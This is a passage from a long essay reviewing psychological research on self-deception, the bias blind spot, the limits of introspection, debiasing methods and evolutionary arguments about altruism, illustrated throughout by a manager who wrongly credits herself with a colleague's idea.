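Two further predictions had weaker support. Letting participants choose their feedback didn't significantly widen the gap in beliefs. The estimated effect of confidence on how persuasive the essays were was significant in the laboratory but not online. When the two samples were combined, each extra question that participants believed they had got right raised the reviewers' guesses by an estimated 0.63 questions. This estimate assumes that the order of the tasks affected the essays only through confidence, but participants who had just checked ten easy questions could also mention in their essays how well they did on them. In the published version, Soldà and colleagues call this result "suggestive evidence".

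Van Leeuwen proposed that people sometimes deceive themselves as a result of trying to deceive others. The online participants stated their beliefs after writing a persuasive essay, which fits his account at least as well as Trivers's. The Munich contestants were already more confident before they met anyone, which fits Trivers's account better, unless they had begun rehearsing in their heads.

### Debaters who come to believe their side

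In *Self-Persuasion* (2021), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. Organisers randomly assigned debaters to argue for or against a motion, with 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the debaters spoke, the researchers asked them about factual statements that would help one side. For a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, one statement was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. Debaters could win money for accurate answers.

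The two sides' beliefs about such facts differed by 7.2 percentage points, with each side leaning towards the facts that suited it. Their estimates of how likely the motion's supporters were to win in other rooms, where a debater's own skill made no difference, differed by 5.9 points. Each gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation. Debaters could also divide money between charities, some of which favoured one side of the motion. The two sides' choices did not clearly differ before the debate and differed only slightly afterwards.

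A wish to think well of oneself doesn't easily explain these gaps, because the debaters had held their positions for only a quarter of an hour and facts about the Schengen area don't flatter anyone personally. An hour of debate didn't reliably narrow the gaps, although debaters could list more opposing arguments afterwards. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference either. The bias cost a debater about €0.19 in expected winnings with the small prize and €2 with the large one, so C would be low in the earlier model of when believing a lie is beneficial.

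The gap in factual beliefs was 10.0 points among less experienced debaters and 4.1 among more experienced ones. Practice may have reduced the bias, or people who easily see both sides may stay in debating longer. Experience made no difference to the gap in confidence about which side would win. The competitions' judges predicted the confidence gap almost exactly and overestimated the factual gap by about a third. People involved in debating evidently know that the bias exists, even if debaters can't feel it while preparing a speech.

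Schwardmann and colleagues trace part of the effect to preparation. Debaters think up more arguments for their own side and then don't correct for that imbalance. This can happen even if they don't unconsciously know the truth. The researchers also found that debaters whose beliefs already matched their assigned side scored higher, which fits the idea that belief helps persuasion, though those beliefs were not randomly assigned.

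The effects in the competitions averaged about 21% of those in the laboratory studies the researchers reviewed. The researchers suggest that journals may favour striking results and that laboratory researchers may pick topics likely to produce them. They knew of only one exact replication in this literature, which repeated a 1995 mock-trial experiment by Babcock and colleagues. In the original experiment, negotiators disagreed more about a fair settlement if they learned which side they were on before reading the case. Hippel and Hoeppner repeated it in 2019 and found an effect about half as large. Arguing for a position seems to shift beliefs, but by less than the early experiments indicated.

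### Do self-deceivers know the truth underneath?

None of these experiments shows that people still held an accurate belief in their minds. Gur and Sackeim (1979), in *Self-Deception: A Concept in Search of a Phenomenon*, tried to show this in the two voice experiments that Trivers cites, each with 60 undergraduates. They also wanted to show that errors in identifying voices had a motive, so in the second experiment they first arranged for students to succeed or fail at something. Students who had failed were more likely to deny their own voices, and those who had succeeded were more likely to make mistakes about other people's.

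Gibbins and Douglas (1985), in *Voice recognition and self-deception*, found almost the same mismatch between people's reports and their skin reactions when the target was someone else's voice. The mismatch may therefore reflect how people recognise voices in general, rather than a wish to avoid themselves. Sackeim and Gur replied by pointing to the evidence about motives, for which Gibbins and Douglas offered other explanations. Whoever is right, the experiments provide little evidence about persuasion, because the students had no one to convince.

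### Does feedback wear self-deception down?

In *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception*, Zoë Chance and colleagues gave 71 people four trivia tests of ten questions each and paid them 25 cents per correct answer. Half had an answer key at the bottom of the first test and were told they could check their answers but should do their own work. That half reported an average score of 7.9, against 4.5 for the others. Before taking each later test, which had no key, everyone looked it over and predicted their score.

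The people who had been given the key predicted a score of 6.3 on the second test and got 4.9. They overestimated their scores by 0.66 questions on the third test and by 0.42 on the fourth, when the gap was no longer statistically significant. In standard deviations, the gap shrank from 0.73 to 0.35 to 0.20. People who scored high on a questionnaire about self-deception accounted for most of the overestimation, while the low scorers' predictions did not differ significantly from their results. With about 18 people in each half, this is only weak evidence that some people deceive themselves more than others.

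The evidence that self-deception comes back is weaker than the title suggests. In the second study, with 148 people, those with an answer key got another one on the third test. They then overestimated their fourth score by 0.47 questions. This overestimate was statistically significant in the larger sample, but it was almost the same as the 0.42 in the first study, where the researchers concluded that self-deception had gone. To show a revival, they would have needed a comparison group that had the key only once.

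Research in this area also faces wider doubts. Questions about data in other papers by Francesca Gino, who co-wrote *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception*, led her collaborators to record who had collected the data for their joint work. Her three co-authors on that paper say she wasn't involved in collecting data for either of its studies. The paper also draws on a theory that people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking well of themselves, which was based partly on a well-known finding that moral reminders reduce cheating. When Verschuere and colleagues repeated that experiment across many laboratories, people with a chance to cheat claimed slightly more correct answers after a moral reminder, and the difference was compatible with no effect. This weakens the paper's explanation of why people cheated only a little, but it doesn't undermine the predictions that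 Chance and colleagues measured.

Expecting feedback may matter as well as getting it. *Motivated Beliefs and Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, an experiment summarised in the dissertation *The evolution and economic consequences of overconfidence*, found that people interpreted news about their own rank optimistically when they didn't expect to learn the truth soon, but neutrally when they were about to learn it. The dissertation's explanation is that people enjoy a flattering belief while it lasts. This competes with Trivers's account of overconfidence, and may help to explain why the Munich control group was overconfident even though they had nobody to persuade. The finding also suggests that the manager would judge her part in the project more fairly if she knew that her colleague's email would be shown at the board meeting.

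### From an experiment to an evolved trait

The experiments give fairly good evidence that people bias their private beliefs when they stand to gain from persuading others. They don't show that natural selection favoured this tendency because it made our ancestors better liars. Someone who has watched confident classmates win elections and confident colleagues win promotions could learn the habit without any special adaptation for it. Schwardmann and van der Weele call managing one's confidence "an adaptive cognitive technology", but their results support "adaptive" only in the sense of useful now, not evolved for that use. The participants were students, online workers and competitive debaters, so the experiments can't show that the tendency is universal. Its strength also can't be fixed if an offer of €15 is enough to increase it.

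Critics have long complained that evolutionary explanations of behaviour can't be tested. In the 1970s, Stephen Jay Gould compared many of them to Rudyard Kipling's *Just So Stories*, which give fanciful accounts of how animals got their traits. He and Richard Lewontin objected that biologists accepted explanations because they were plausible and didn't let evidence rule them out.

Costello, Sedlacek and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Psychology Hypotheses Are Testable and Falsifiable*, reply that this criticism is out of date, because researchers have since tested such hypotheses and rejected several. These include the hypotheses that male homosexuality evolved because gay men helped their relatives to reproduce, and that women's preferences in men shift around ovulation. Costello and colleagues worry that many academics still believe the criticism, but in the survey they cite, 111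 academics rated the claim that evolutionary psychology's theories are unfalsifiable at an average of 2.89 on a five-point scale, which is close to neutral.

According to Costello and colleagues, a falsifiable hypothesis makes a concrete prediction that obtainable evidence could contradict, and the hypothesis can't still be true if the prediction fails. Trivers's theory meets the first requirement well, since the Munich experiment could easily have found no gap, but it meets the second less well. If there had been no gap, a defender could have said that €15 was too little, or that a laboratory is too unlike the conditions in which people evolved. Von Hippel and Trivers also made the theory harder to refute when they extended it to cases where the self-deceiver hasn't stored the truth.

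A more precise version of the theory would predict that listeners catch sincere believers less often than conscious liars who tell the same falsehood, and that this advantage grows as listeners get better at spotting lies. Failure to find the advantage in careful experiments would seriously weaken the theory. Even if experiments did find it, learning could still be the explanation. Evidence from very different societies, or from children who have had little time to learn that confidence pays, could help to distinguish learning from evolution.

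Costello and colleagues describe evolutionary psychology as a hierarchy, with general evolutionary theory at the top and specific hypotheses and predictions further down. Researchers can reasonably reject a hypothesis while keeping the theory above it, so the rejected hypotheses that Costello and colleagues cite don't show that a broad claim such as "selection hid our motives from us" is as easy to refute.

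The claim in step 4, that people can never be otherwise, looks much easier to refute, because one clear exception would be enough. A debater who correctly accepts a fact that hurts her side seems to be an exception, at least about that fact. Someone who believes step 4 could answer that she must be deceiving herself about something deeper, such as why she wants to look fair. But if he gives that answer every time, no experiment could count against his claim, so the experiments that found bias can't support it either.

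## Can people notice and correct their own biases well enough to be rational?

The bias blind spot is the tendency to see bias in others more readily than in oneself. For example, *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (Pronin, 2006) reports that doctors accept that gifts from drug companies sway other doctors but think that they personally resist. The blind spot is some of the best evidence for step 3 of the argument, that introspection can't reveal people's hidden motives. People can't correct biases they can't find, so the blind spot also supports step 4, unless people can find their biases by means other than introspection.

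### Bias as other people's problem

In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross described eight biases to 24 Stanford students, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and the average American's at 6.75. Stanford students might be right to think they reason better than most people, so the researchers asked another class to compare themselves with their classmates. These students still rated themselves less biased, though the gap shrank to 0.8 points. Travellers at San Francisco airport also thought they were less biased than the other travellers there.

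People don't claim to be better than others at everything. The students who compared themselves with classmates thought they were, if anything, slightly more prone to procrastinating, fearing public speaking and underestimating how long their work would take. A missed deadline is hard to overlook, but someone who judges an attractive speaker too kindly gets no similar sign of the error.

Being told about a bias didn't help much either. In another study, 91 Stanford students compared themselves with other Stanford students on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. The researchers then explained that 70 to 80% of people do this, and asked how the most objective measures available would rate them. Only 19 of the 79 expected a less flattering result. Most stood by their ratings, and 13% thought they had been too modest. As with Trivers's professors,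 they can't all have been right. If the group was typical of Stanford, at least 34 of the 79 were wrong, and at least 15 of those still didn't expect a less flattering result.

In *Bias Blind Spot* (2015), Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues surveyed 661 Americans about 14 biases. About 85% rated themselves as less biased than the average American by a margin that was at least marginally significant, and only one person rated themselves as clearly more biased. In a subgroup of 100 people, those who saw themselves as especially unbiased compared with others did not score significantly better or worse on tests of decision-making.

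Pronin explains the blind spot mainly by the different evidence people use to judge themselves and others. Bias usually works unconsciously, so someone who searches her thoughts for a biased motive finds none and takes this as good evidence that she was fair. She can't search anyone else's thoughts, so she judges other people by what they do and by what she knows about people in general. When the manager examines her conscience, she finds no wish to cheat her colleague. If another manager had left out a colleague's name, she would notice that he stood to gain from it.

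Pronin and Kugler's *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (2007) supports this explanation. Their participants gave more weight to thoughts and motives than to behaviour when judging their own bias, but not when judging other people's. Pronin also reports that people keep their blind spot even when they have detailed access to others' thoughts, so a lack of information about other minds isn't the only cause.

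In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022), Mandel, Collins and colleagues found the blind spot again in two experiments with 1,057 people, but they doubt that introspection explains it. Participants who relied more on introspection for themselves than for others had slightly larger blind spots, but the correlation was only 0.11, which accounts for about 1% of the variation between people. This weak correlation can't rule out introspection as the cause of the average gap, since nearly everyone might rely on it more for themselves to a similar degree. The measure may also be unreliable, because it asks people to report how they reached a judgement, and they may not know.

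Mandel and colleagues think the wording of the surveys explains more. Participants typically read that psychologists have found some bias in people, then rate how strongly the average person shows it. Someone who gives the average person a high rating may just be repeating what she read, which implies nothing about her in particular. In the team's second experiment, 78% of participants rated others above the midpoint of the scale, but 62% also rated themselves above it. So most participants admitted to a fair amount of bias, but thought others had more. The original Stanford students also rated a parent as less biased than the average American, and about as biased as themselves.

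One of the original experiments is harder to explain by wording. Pronin and colleagues gave pairs of students a fake test of social intelligence, then told one student that he had done well and the other that he had done badly. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the student with the high score thought the test was more valid than his partner did. The students in those 15 pairs then saw both scores and both opinions of the test, and thought the score had influenced their partner's opinion more than their own (4.30 against 3.57 on a seven-point scale). They were judging a particular person rather than an average one. But the sample was small, and a similar question about "self-protective" tendencies showed no significant difference. The blind spot is well established, but its cause is still uncertain.

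### Reasons that weren't the reasons

People also make mistakes about why they chose something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

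In another of their studies, students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name things such as a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of related answers like "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Students almost never gave the word pairs as a reason, and said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people infer the causes of their choices from general ideas about what makes people choose things, rather than observing those causes, and are right when the true cause is also a plausible one.

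Researchers can even get people to defend choices they never made. *People confabulate with high confidence when their decisions are supported by weak internal variables* describes "choice blindness" experiments in which participants look at pictures of two faces and pick the more attractive one. The experimenter sometimes hands them the picture they rejected and asks why they preferred it, and they explain what makes that face more attractive.

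*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends introspection, arguing that critics confuse the process of deciding with its causes. A shopper may correctly report that she compared the stockings and took the pair that seemed best, without knowing what made that pair seem best. The defence is fair, but it doesn't help the manager much, because she might accurately describe how she weighed her colleague's contribution and still not know why his email seemed unimportant.

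*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence for introspection. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, or pairs of films, that differed on nine attributes, such as size and traffic noise for homes. The researchers estimated from these choices how much weight each person gave each attribute, and compared the estimates with the weights the person reported. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Decision scientists shown a description of the home studies had predicted 0.44.

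The participants described how much weight they gave each factor more accurately than other people who saw all the same choices and earned money for accuracy, so they weren't simply drawing conclusions from their own behaviour. But accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and people who considered themselves insightful were not reliably more accurate.

These choices had low stakes, and people have little reason to deceive themselves about how much they care about kitchens, whereas the manager has a reason to overlook her wish for promotion. People may know their own minds fairly well when the truth is harmless but less well when it would embarrass them. Morris and colleagues didn't test cases where the truth would be embarrassing, so their results limit step 3 but don't refute it.

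### Intelligence is little protection

The bias blind spot is the tendency to believe that one is less biased than others. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot*, found that it was at least as large in people with greater cognitive ability as in other people. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, points out that West and colleagues also say most cognitive biases are weaker in people of higher ability, so some readers were wrong to conclude from the finding that clever people are more biased.

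Intelligence gives little protection against motivated reasoning either. Stanovich (2013) reviews research on myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence and arguments in ways that favour one's existing opinions, and finds that the size of the bias is only very weakly related to intelligence. A more intelligent manager may be better at spotting a statistical mistake but no better at reading a colleague's email fairly.

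West and colleagues also found that people without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases, which suggests that admitting you're biased isn't enough to correct it. A manager who says "I'm probably as biased as everyone else" still doesn't know which way she is wrong about a particular project, or by how much.

### Finding a bias by its effects

The eye has a blind spot too, where the optic nerve leaves the retina. People don't see a hole there because the brain fills it in, but they can locate it by closing one eye, moving a dot across a page and noting where the dot disappears.

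Biases in judgement can be found in a similar way. None of the shoppers knew that position had affected her choice, and honest reflection doesn't seem to have helped. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by counting which pairs people chose, though they had set up the study to test the effect of smell. A suspicious shopper could do the same at home by having someone shuffle the stockings several times and judging them after each shuffle. So step 3 can be largely true without step 4 following from it.

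The manager could count as well. Suppose that dated messages survive for 24 of her team's past ideas, and show that 12 were hers and 12 were other people's. Her reports credit her with all 12 of her own and with five of the others. If honest mistakes were equally likely to go in either direction, the chance that all five would favour her is

(½)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%

This would be good evidence that her mistakes lean one way, but it wouldn't show why. She might want the credit, or she might remember her own thinking more vividly than other people's emails. She can correct for the bias without knowing its cause, for instance by checking the messages before she credits herself with anything.

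A biased person also has to interpret the count. The manager might decide that three of the five cases were "really" joint efforts. This problem is serious if she chooses the cases and sets the rules after seeing the results, but much less so if she writes down beforehand what will count as someone's idea and asks another person to do the counting.

A reviewer who is biased can still help catch someone else's bias. Suppose a manager misses a slanted sentence in her report 60% of the time, and a reviewer misses it 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it only 18% of the time (0.6 × 0.3). If the reviewer will also be promoted when the manager looks good, he will tend to miss the same sentences she does, and his review will help much less. Review works best when the reviewer and the writer have different things to gain, which is more realistic than requiring a reviewer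 with no bias.

### Can training reduce bias?

Telling people to be fair usually isn't enough. Pronin reports that warning people about a bias has had only limited success. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston gave students with strong views on capital punishment mixed evidence about whether it deters murder. Asking the students to be as objective as a judge or juror did not reduce their bias towards evidence for their own side. The bias did fall when they were asked a more specific question, which was whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite.

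Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff found something similar in *Creating Convergence* (1997), which used a mock lawsuit like the one in the 1995 experiment. Reading about self-serving bias didn't make negotiators' own predictions fairer, because they expected the bias to affect the other side. When negotiators listed the weaknesses in their own case, the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%.

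Scopelliti and colleagues tested whether a short article could reduce the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what people do by their character and overlook their situation. The article explained the error and how to correct for it. Among 297 participants, those who read it then made about 30% fewer such errors than those who read an unrelated article. The training had no significant effect on people with unusually large blind spots, those who scored above 2.55. The average score in the earlier survey was 1.48, with a standard deviation of 0.95. Participants were tested immediately after reading the article, so it is unclear how long the benefit lasts.

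Morewedge and colleagues tested the effects of training over longer periods in *Debiasing Decisions* (2015). In two experiments covering six biases, including the bias blind spot, participants either watched a training video or played a computer game that gave them practice and personal feedback. The games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced it by at least 19% both times. A single session therefore had a lasting effect, though the benefit of the games faded somewhat and most of the bias remained.

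Skills learned in training often fail to carry over to situations where nobody mentions bias. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge tested this in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019). They trained 290 graduate students, some before and some after the students worked on a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The students didn't know the case was connected to the training. Those trained beforehand were 29% less likely to choose the inferior option, which people tend to choose if they look only for evidence that confirms their first idea. This is better evidence than another quiz would be, even though the timetable rather than a random draw decided who trained first, and a business-school case differs from a real launch decision.

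Pronin reports that teaching people how little introspection reveals about bias removed their blind spot. She left open whether they then did anything to correct their biases, and the finding by West and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that they would.

### Keeping score

Forecasting makes some errors hard to deny, because the forecaster commits herself before anyone knows the answer. Researchers often use the Brier score, which for a single yes-or-no question is

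(p − x)²

where p is the probability she gave, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If events of some kind really happen with probability q, her average score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She can't do anything about the second part, which comes from the uncertainty of the events. The first part is smallest when p equals q, so she does best by reporting the true probability.

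Suppose she says 90% about things that happen 70% of the time. Her average score is 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25. She would have scored the same by answering 50% to everything, so her overconfidence has wiped out the value of what she knows. If she notices this in her record and starts saying 70%, her score improves to 0.21. She is then better calibrated, meaning that her stated probabilities match how often she is right, even though she hasn't discovered why she was overconfident.

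In 2011, the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers began a large test of such methods in a tournament for forecasting world events. They randomly assigned volunteers to training or no training, and to work alone or in teams. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved accuracy, as measured by Brier scores, by 6 to 11% in each of four years. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers et al., 2014) reports that working in teams also helped.

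The gains from training are modest, and the method needs questions with clear answers, such as whether a treaty will be signed by June. The manager's belief about her project is harder to test than that, but easier than a belief about whether someone is a good friend. Before she opens her colleague's email, she could write down the probability that it contains the main idea. If she writes 20% and the idea is there, she has evidence against her memory that she would find hard to explain away. One surprise could be bad luck, but a dozen such predictions would show whether she can trust her memory about who deserves credit.

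### Other people as checks

Friends know some things about a person better than she does. Simine Vazire asked 165 students to rate themselves, had friends and strangers rate them too, and compared the ratings with tests and behaviour in the laboratory. In *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), she reports that people were the best judges of their own anxiety, but friends were better judges of their intelligence and creativity. All three groups judged talkativeness about equally well. This roughly fits the idea that people have useful private evidence about their feelings but find it hard to be objective about traits they want to have. Friends aren't neutral either, so someone who wants a frank opinion might do better to ask a colleague with no reason to please her.

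Arguing with other people can also improve reasoning. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011) that human reasoning evolved mainly for argument, to persuade others and to judge what they say. This would explain why people easily find reasons for their own side and don't examine them closely. We would also expect them to examine other people's reasons more carefully.

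In the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle, people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Moshman and Geil found in *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998) that only 9% of students working alone got it right, compared with 75% of small groups. Some groups found the answer even though none of their members had solved the puzzle alone, so the groups weren't just copying their cleverest member.

Trouche and colleagues tested the difference between producing and judging arguments more directly in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). Participants solved reasoning problems and gave arguments for their answers, then evaluated arguments supposedly from other people, one of which was actually their own. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected it, and they were more likely to do so if it was bad. They were able to see the flaws in their own arguments, but did so only when they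 thought the arguments were someone else's.

This result is especially damaging to step 4 because it suggests that people often already have the ability to correct a bias. If Mercier and Sperber are right about where that ability came from, natural selection gave people both a biased way of producing arguments and a fairly good way of checking them. Even if their evolutionary account is wrong, the experiments still show that discussion helps.

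Discussion doesn't always help. People can recognise the answer to the card puzzle once someone explains it, but many disputes have no such answer. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie asked small groups from a liberal city and a conservative city in Colorado to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions. Each group came from a single city. Afterwards, the liberal groups were more liberal and most of the conservative groups were more conservative. The manager would gain little from discussing the credit with friends who already think she is underappreciated.

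People also ignore much of the advice they get. Scopelliti and colleagues asked 178 people to guess the weights of household objects, showed them another person's guess and let them revise their own. They measured the weight a person gave to this advice as

(final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

so that someone who moved from 10 pounds to 12 after seeing a guess of 20 would score 0.2. People with small blind spots scored about 0.22 and people with large ones about 0.16. Neither group moved very far, and those who thought they were least biased moved least. An adviser's opinion may therefore need more force than a polite suggestion, such as the power to send a report back.

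### Perfect rationality and useful rationality

Nobody can be perfectly rational, and this would be true even if evolution had never favoured self-deception. Suppose a person has many complicated beliefs about 100 yes-or-no facts and wants to know whether those beliefs could all be true together. There are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) combinations of the facts, so checking them one by one at a billion per second could take 40 trillion years. Shortcuts make many such problems far easier, but every finite mind, like every computer, has limited time and memory, and deciding how long to think also takes time.

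No one meets the purity standard, so it is more useful to ask whether people can become reliable enough for the decisions they have to make. If the manager wrongly claims five of every 12 ideas that came from other people, her colleagues shouldn't trust her reports. If dated notes and a reviewer bring this down to one in 12, her reports are much fairer, but whether they are fair enough depends on the stakes. They may be fair enough for a line in a newsletter, but someone should look at the original messages before deciding on a promotion.

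Based on the evidence, she can use several checks that don't rely on introspection, and the most direct is to reread the email. She could also try a version of considering the opposite, swapping the names in the story and asking whether she would still call the idea hers if she had written the email and he had written the report. This only works if she answers honestly. It is safer to give both sets of notes, with the names removed, to someone outside the team and ask who had the idea first. None of these checks is perfect, because he may have first mentioned the idea in a conversation that nobody wrote down. In that case, the fairest report might credit them both and say the record is unclear.

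But a manager who is sure she is fair may see no reason to use any of them. The people who most need a check may be the least likely to look for one, and this is the strongest practical point in favour of step 4. Institutions can avoid this problem by making the check compulsory for everyone.

Medical researchers, for example, may sincerely pick the result that makes a treatment look good if they can choose which one to emphasise after seeing their data. Since about 2000, researchers running large American trials have had to state publicly in advance which outcome they will measure. Kaplan and Irvin compared large trials of heart treatments and supplements funded by one American institute, in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015). Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards.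 Other things also changed over those years, and the treatments available later may have been harder to improve on, so the rule may not explain the whole drop. But it makes it easy to see when researchers have switched outcomes, whether or not they admit to any bias.

The manager's company could require every project report to include the earliest dated message containing the main idea. She might still remember the idea as hers, but the board would see her colleague's email.

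## Can an evolved mind have truly altruistic motives?

An old email can show the board whose idea it was, but not why the manager gives her colleague the credit. She might want his career to go well, or want the board to admire her generosity. Psychological egoists think her ultimate aim must be some benefit to herself, even if she doesn't know it, and some writers believe evolution proves the egoists right. Doris and colleagues quote the biologist Michael Ghiselin: "Scratch an 'altruist' and watch a 'hypocrite' bleed."

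### Selfish genes and unselfish people

Richard Dawkins wrote in *The Selfish Gene* that "we are born selfish", but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism*, he later asked readers to ignore such "rogue" sentences. He called genes selfish only as a metaphor, since genes don't want anything. A gene spreads if its effects lead to more copies of it, and one of those effects could be a brain that cares about other people.

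A father who gets up for his crying baby isn't necessarily trying to leave descendants, even if selection favoured his concern because it helped fathers leave them. The encyclopedia uses William James's comparison to a ship that burns coal to cross the ocean, where the coal causes the voyage but isn't its purpose.

This shows only that evolution allows real concern for others. Selection could also have produced parents who look after their children because it makes them feel good. In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argue that direct concern would have been more reliable. When a child cries at night, a parent who wants the child to be well only has to notice that something is wrong. A parent who ultimately wants pleasure must also believe that getting up will feel better than staying in bed, which may well be false on a cold night. If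 parents form each belief 95% of the time, independently of the other, the first parent gets up 95 times in 100 and the second about 90 times (0.95 × 0.95). Sober and Wilson saw no reason to think that pleasure-seeking would have taken less energy or been more likely to arise, so selection could have favored direct concern because it was more reliable.

The philosopher Stephen Stich objected in 2007 that this argument assumes the second parent would give up her belief if the evidence went against it. Selection might have built in a fixed belief that helping one's children feels best, which evidence about cold floors and lost sleep could not change. The pleasure-seeking parent would then be just as reliable. Armin Schulz defended Sober and Wilson in 2011, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism* mentions his later argument that selection can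 also favour altruistic desires because they are efficient. Stich's possibility is hard to rule out, but evolutionary theory gives no particular reason to believe it either. It is reasonable to expect evolution to produce real concern for others, but psychologists have to find out whether people have it.

Parental care is the easiest kind of altruism to explain because children carry their parents' genes. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank explained how selection could favour concern for people outside the family. Suppose two people could start a business in which either could cheat the other without getting caught. Each would earn 4 by working alone and 10 by working together honestly, but a cheat would take 15 and leave her partner with nothing. A purely self-interested person would cheat, so anyone who recognises this will refuse to work with her, and she will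 earn 4. Someone who likes her partner too much to cheat him can earn 10 if people can see this about her.

Frank's explanation works only if sincerity is hard to fake. People don't have to recognise it perfectly, since with these numbers a partnership is worth the risk if the other person is more than 40% likely to be honest. In *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993), Frank, Gilovich and Regan tested how well strangers can predict whether others will cooperate. Participants talked in groups of three for up to half an hour, then privately chose whether to cooperate with each of the others in a game for money, and predicted what the others would do. They chose not to cooperate about 26% of the time, but predictions that a particular person wouldn't cooperate were right 57% of the time. Some groups could make promises, so people may have relied on what others said as well as on signs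 of sincerity.

Frank and Trivers both assume that people's feelings show, but Trivers concludes that the manager benefits from sincerely believing she is fair when she isn't, while Frank concludes that she benefits from being fair. Self-deception should benefit her more than real fairness when others can read her face but can't check what she did, and less when they also learn how she treats people. Our ancestors presumably faced both situations.

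### Who helps when leaving is easy?

The psychologist Daniel Batson looked for altruistic motives by giving people an easier way to get what an egoist would want. *Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) illustrates the method with a woman who is unusually attentive to a wealthy colleague, who wonders whether she likes him or just wants him to take her to a concert. When her father sends her two tickets, she invites someone else, which suggests that she wanted the concert and not the colleague's company.

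In a 1981 experiment, Batson's team had 44 students watch a woman called Elaine receive electric shocks over what seemed to be closed-circuit television. They were really watching a recording of an actor. Elaine was clearly uncomfortable, and explained that a childhood trauma had left her unusually sensitive to shocks. The experimenter then asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place.

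The team tried to raise or lower each student's empathy, by which Batson means feelings such as sympathy and tenderness, with a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in. Her values and interests were either very similar to the student's own or very different. The team also made escape easy or hard by telling some students that they could leave if they refused to help, and others that they would have to watch eight more rounds.

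If students help only to end their own discomfort, fewer of them should help when they can simply leave. But if a student wants Elaine's suffering to stop, leaving doesn't get her what she wants. These are the numbers who agreed to take the shocks:

| | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Low empathy | 2 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| High empathy | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Easy escape sharply reduced helping among students with low empathy, but not among those with high empathy. The groups were small, but Batson and Shaw report similar results from more than half a dozen experiments with this design. In one exception, the experimenters described the shocks as "clearly painful", and even people who felt a good deal of empathy tended to leave if they could. This is compatible with altruism, since someone can want to help Elaine for her own sake but want even more to avoid severe pain.

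Leaving the room may not end a person's distress, though. Someone who walked out on her suffering mother would expect to keep thinking about her, so she might stay and help to make herself feel better. Stocks and colleagues tested this idea in 2009 by varying how easily people expected to put the victim out of their minds. Doris and colleagues report that empathy was still linked to helping when people expected to forget fairly easily. In *Empathic concern drives costly altruism* (2015), FeldmanHall, Dalgleish and colleagues similarly found that a general tendency to sympathise predicted costly helping, while a tendency to become distressed did not.

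### Guilt, rewards and oneness

People might also help because they fear disapproval. In a 1986 experiment, students read notes from a lonely newcomer called Janet and could offer to spend time with her. Some believed that nobody would know if they refused. Even in this group, students who had tried to imagine Janet's feelings offered more time than those who had read the notes objectively.

Guilt is harder to test because people can still feel it after they leave. Batson's team instead gave people excuses for not helping. In one experiment, participants could take shocks in someone's place only if they passed a test, and some were told that most students failed it. A person who only wanted to avoid guilt could volunteer and then not try very hard. People with low empathy did worse when they thought the test was hard, but people with high empathy did better.

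If people help for the pleasure of being the one who helped, they should be disappointed when the problem goes away without them. In another experiment, people expected to be able to save someone from shocks, but some then learned that chance had already removed the threat. Those with high empathy were about as pleased as if they had helped. They might instead have wanted the pleasure of seeing someone recover, so Batson's team later told people that the situation of a person in need had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of improving, and let them choose between hearing from her again and hearing from someone else. People with high empathy were more likely to want to hear from her, but their interest did not rise steadily with the chance of good news, as it should have if they were seeking that pleasure.

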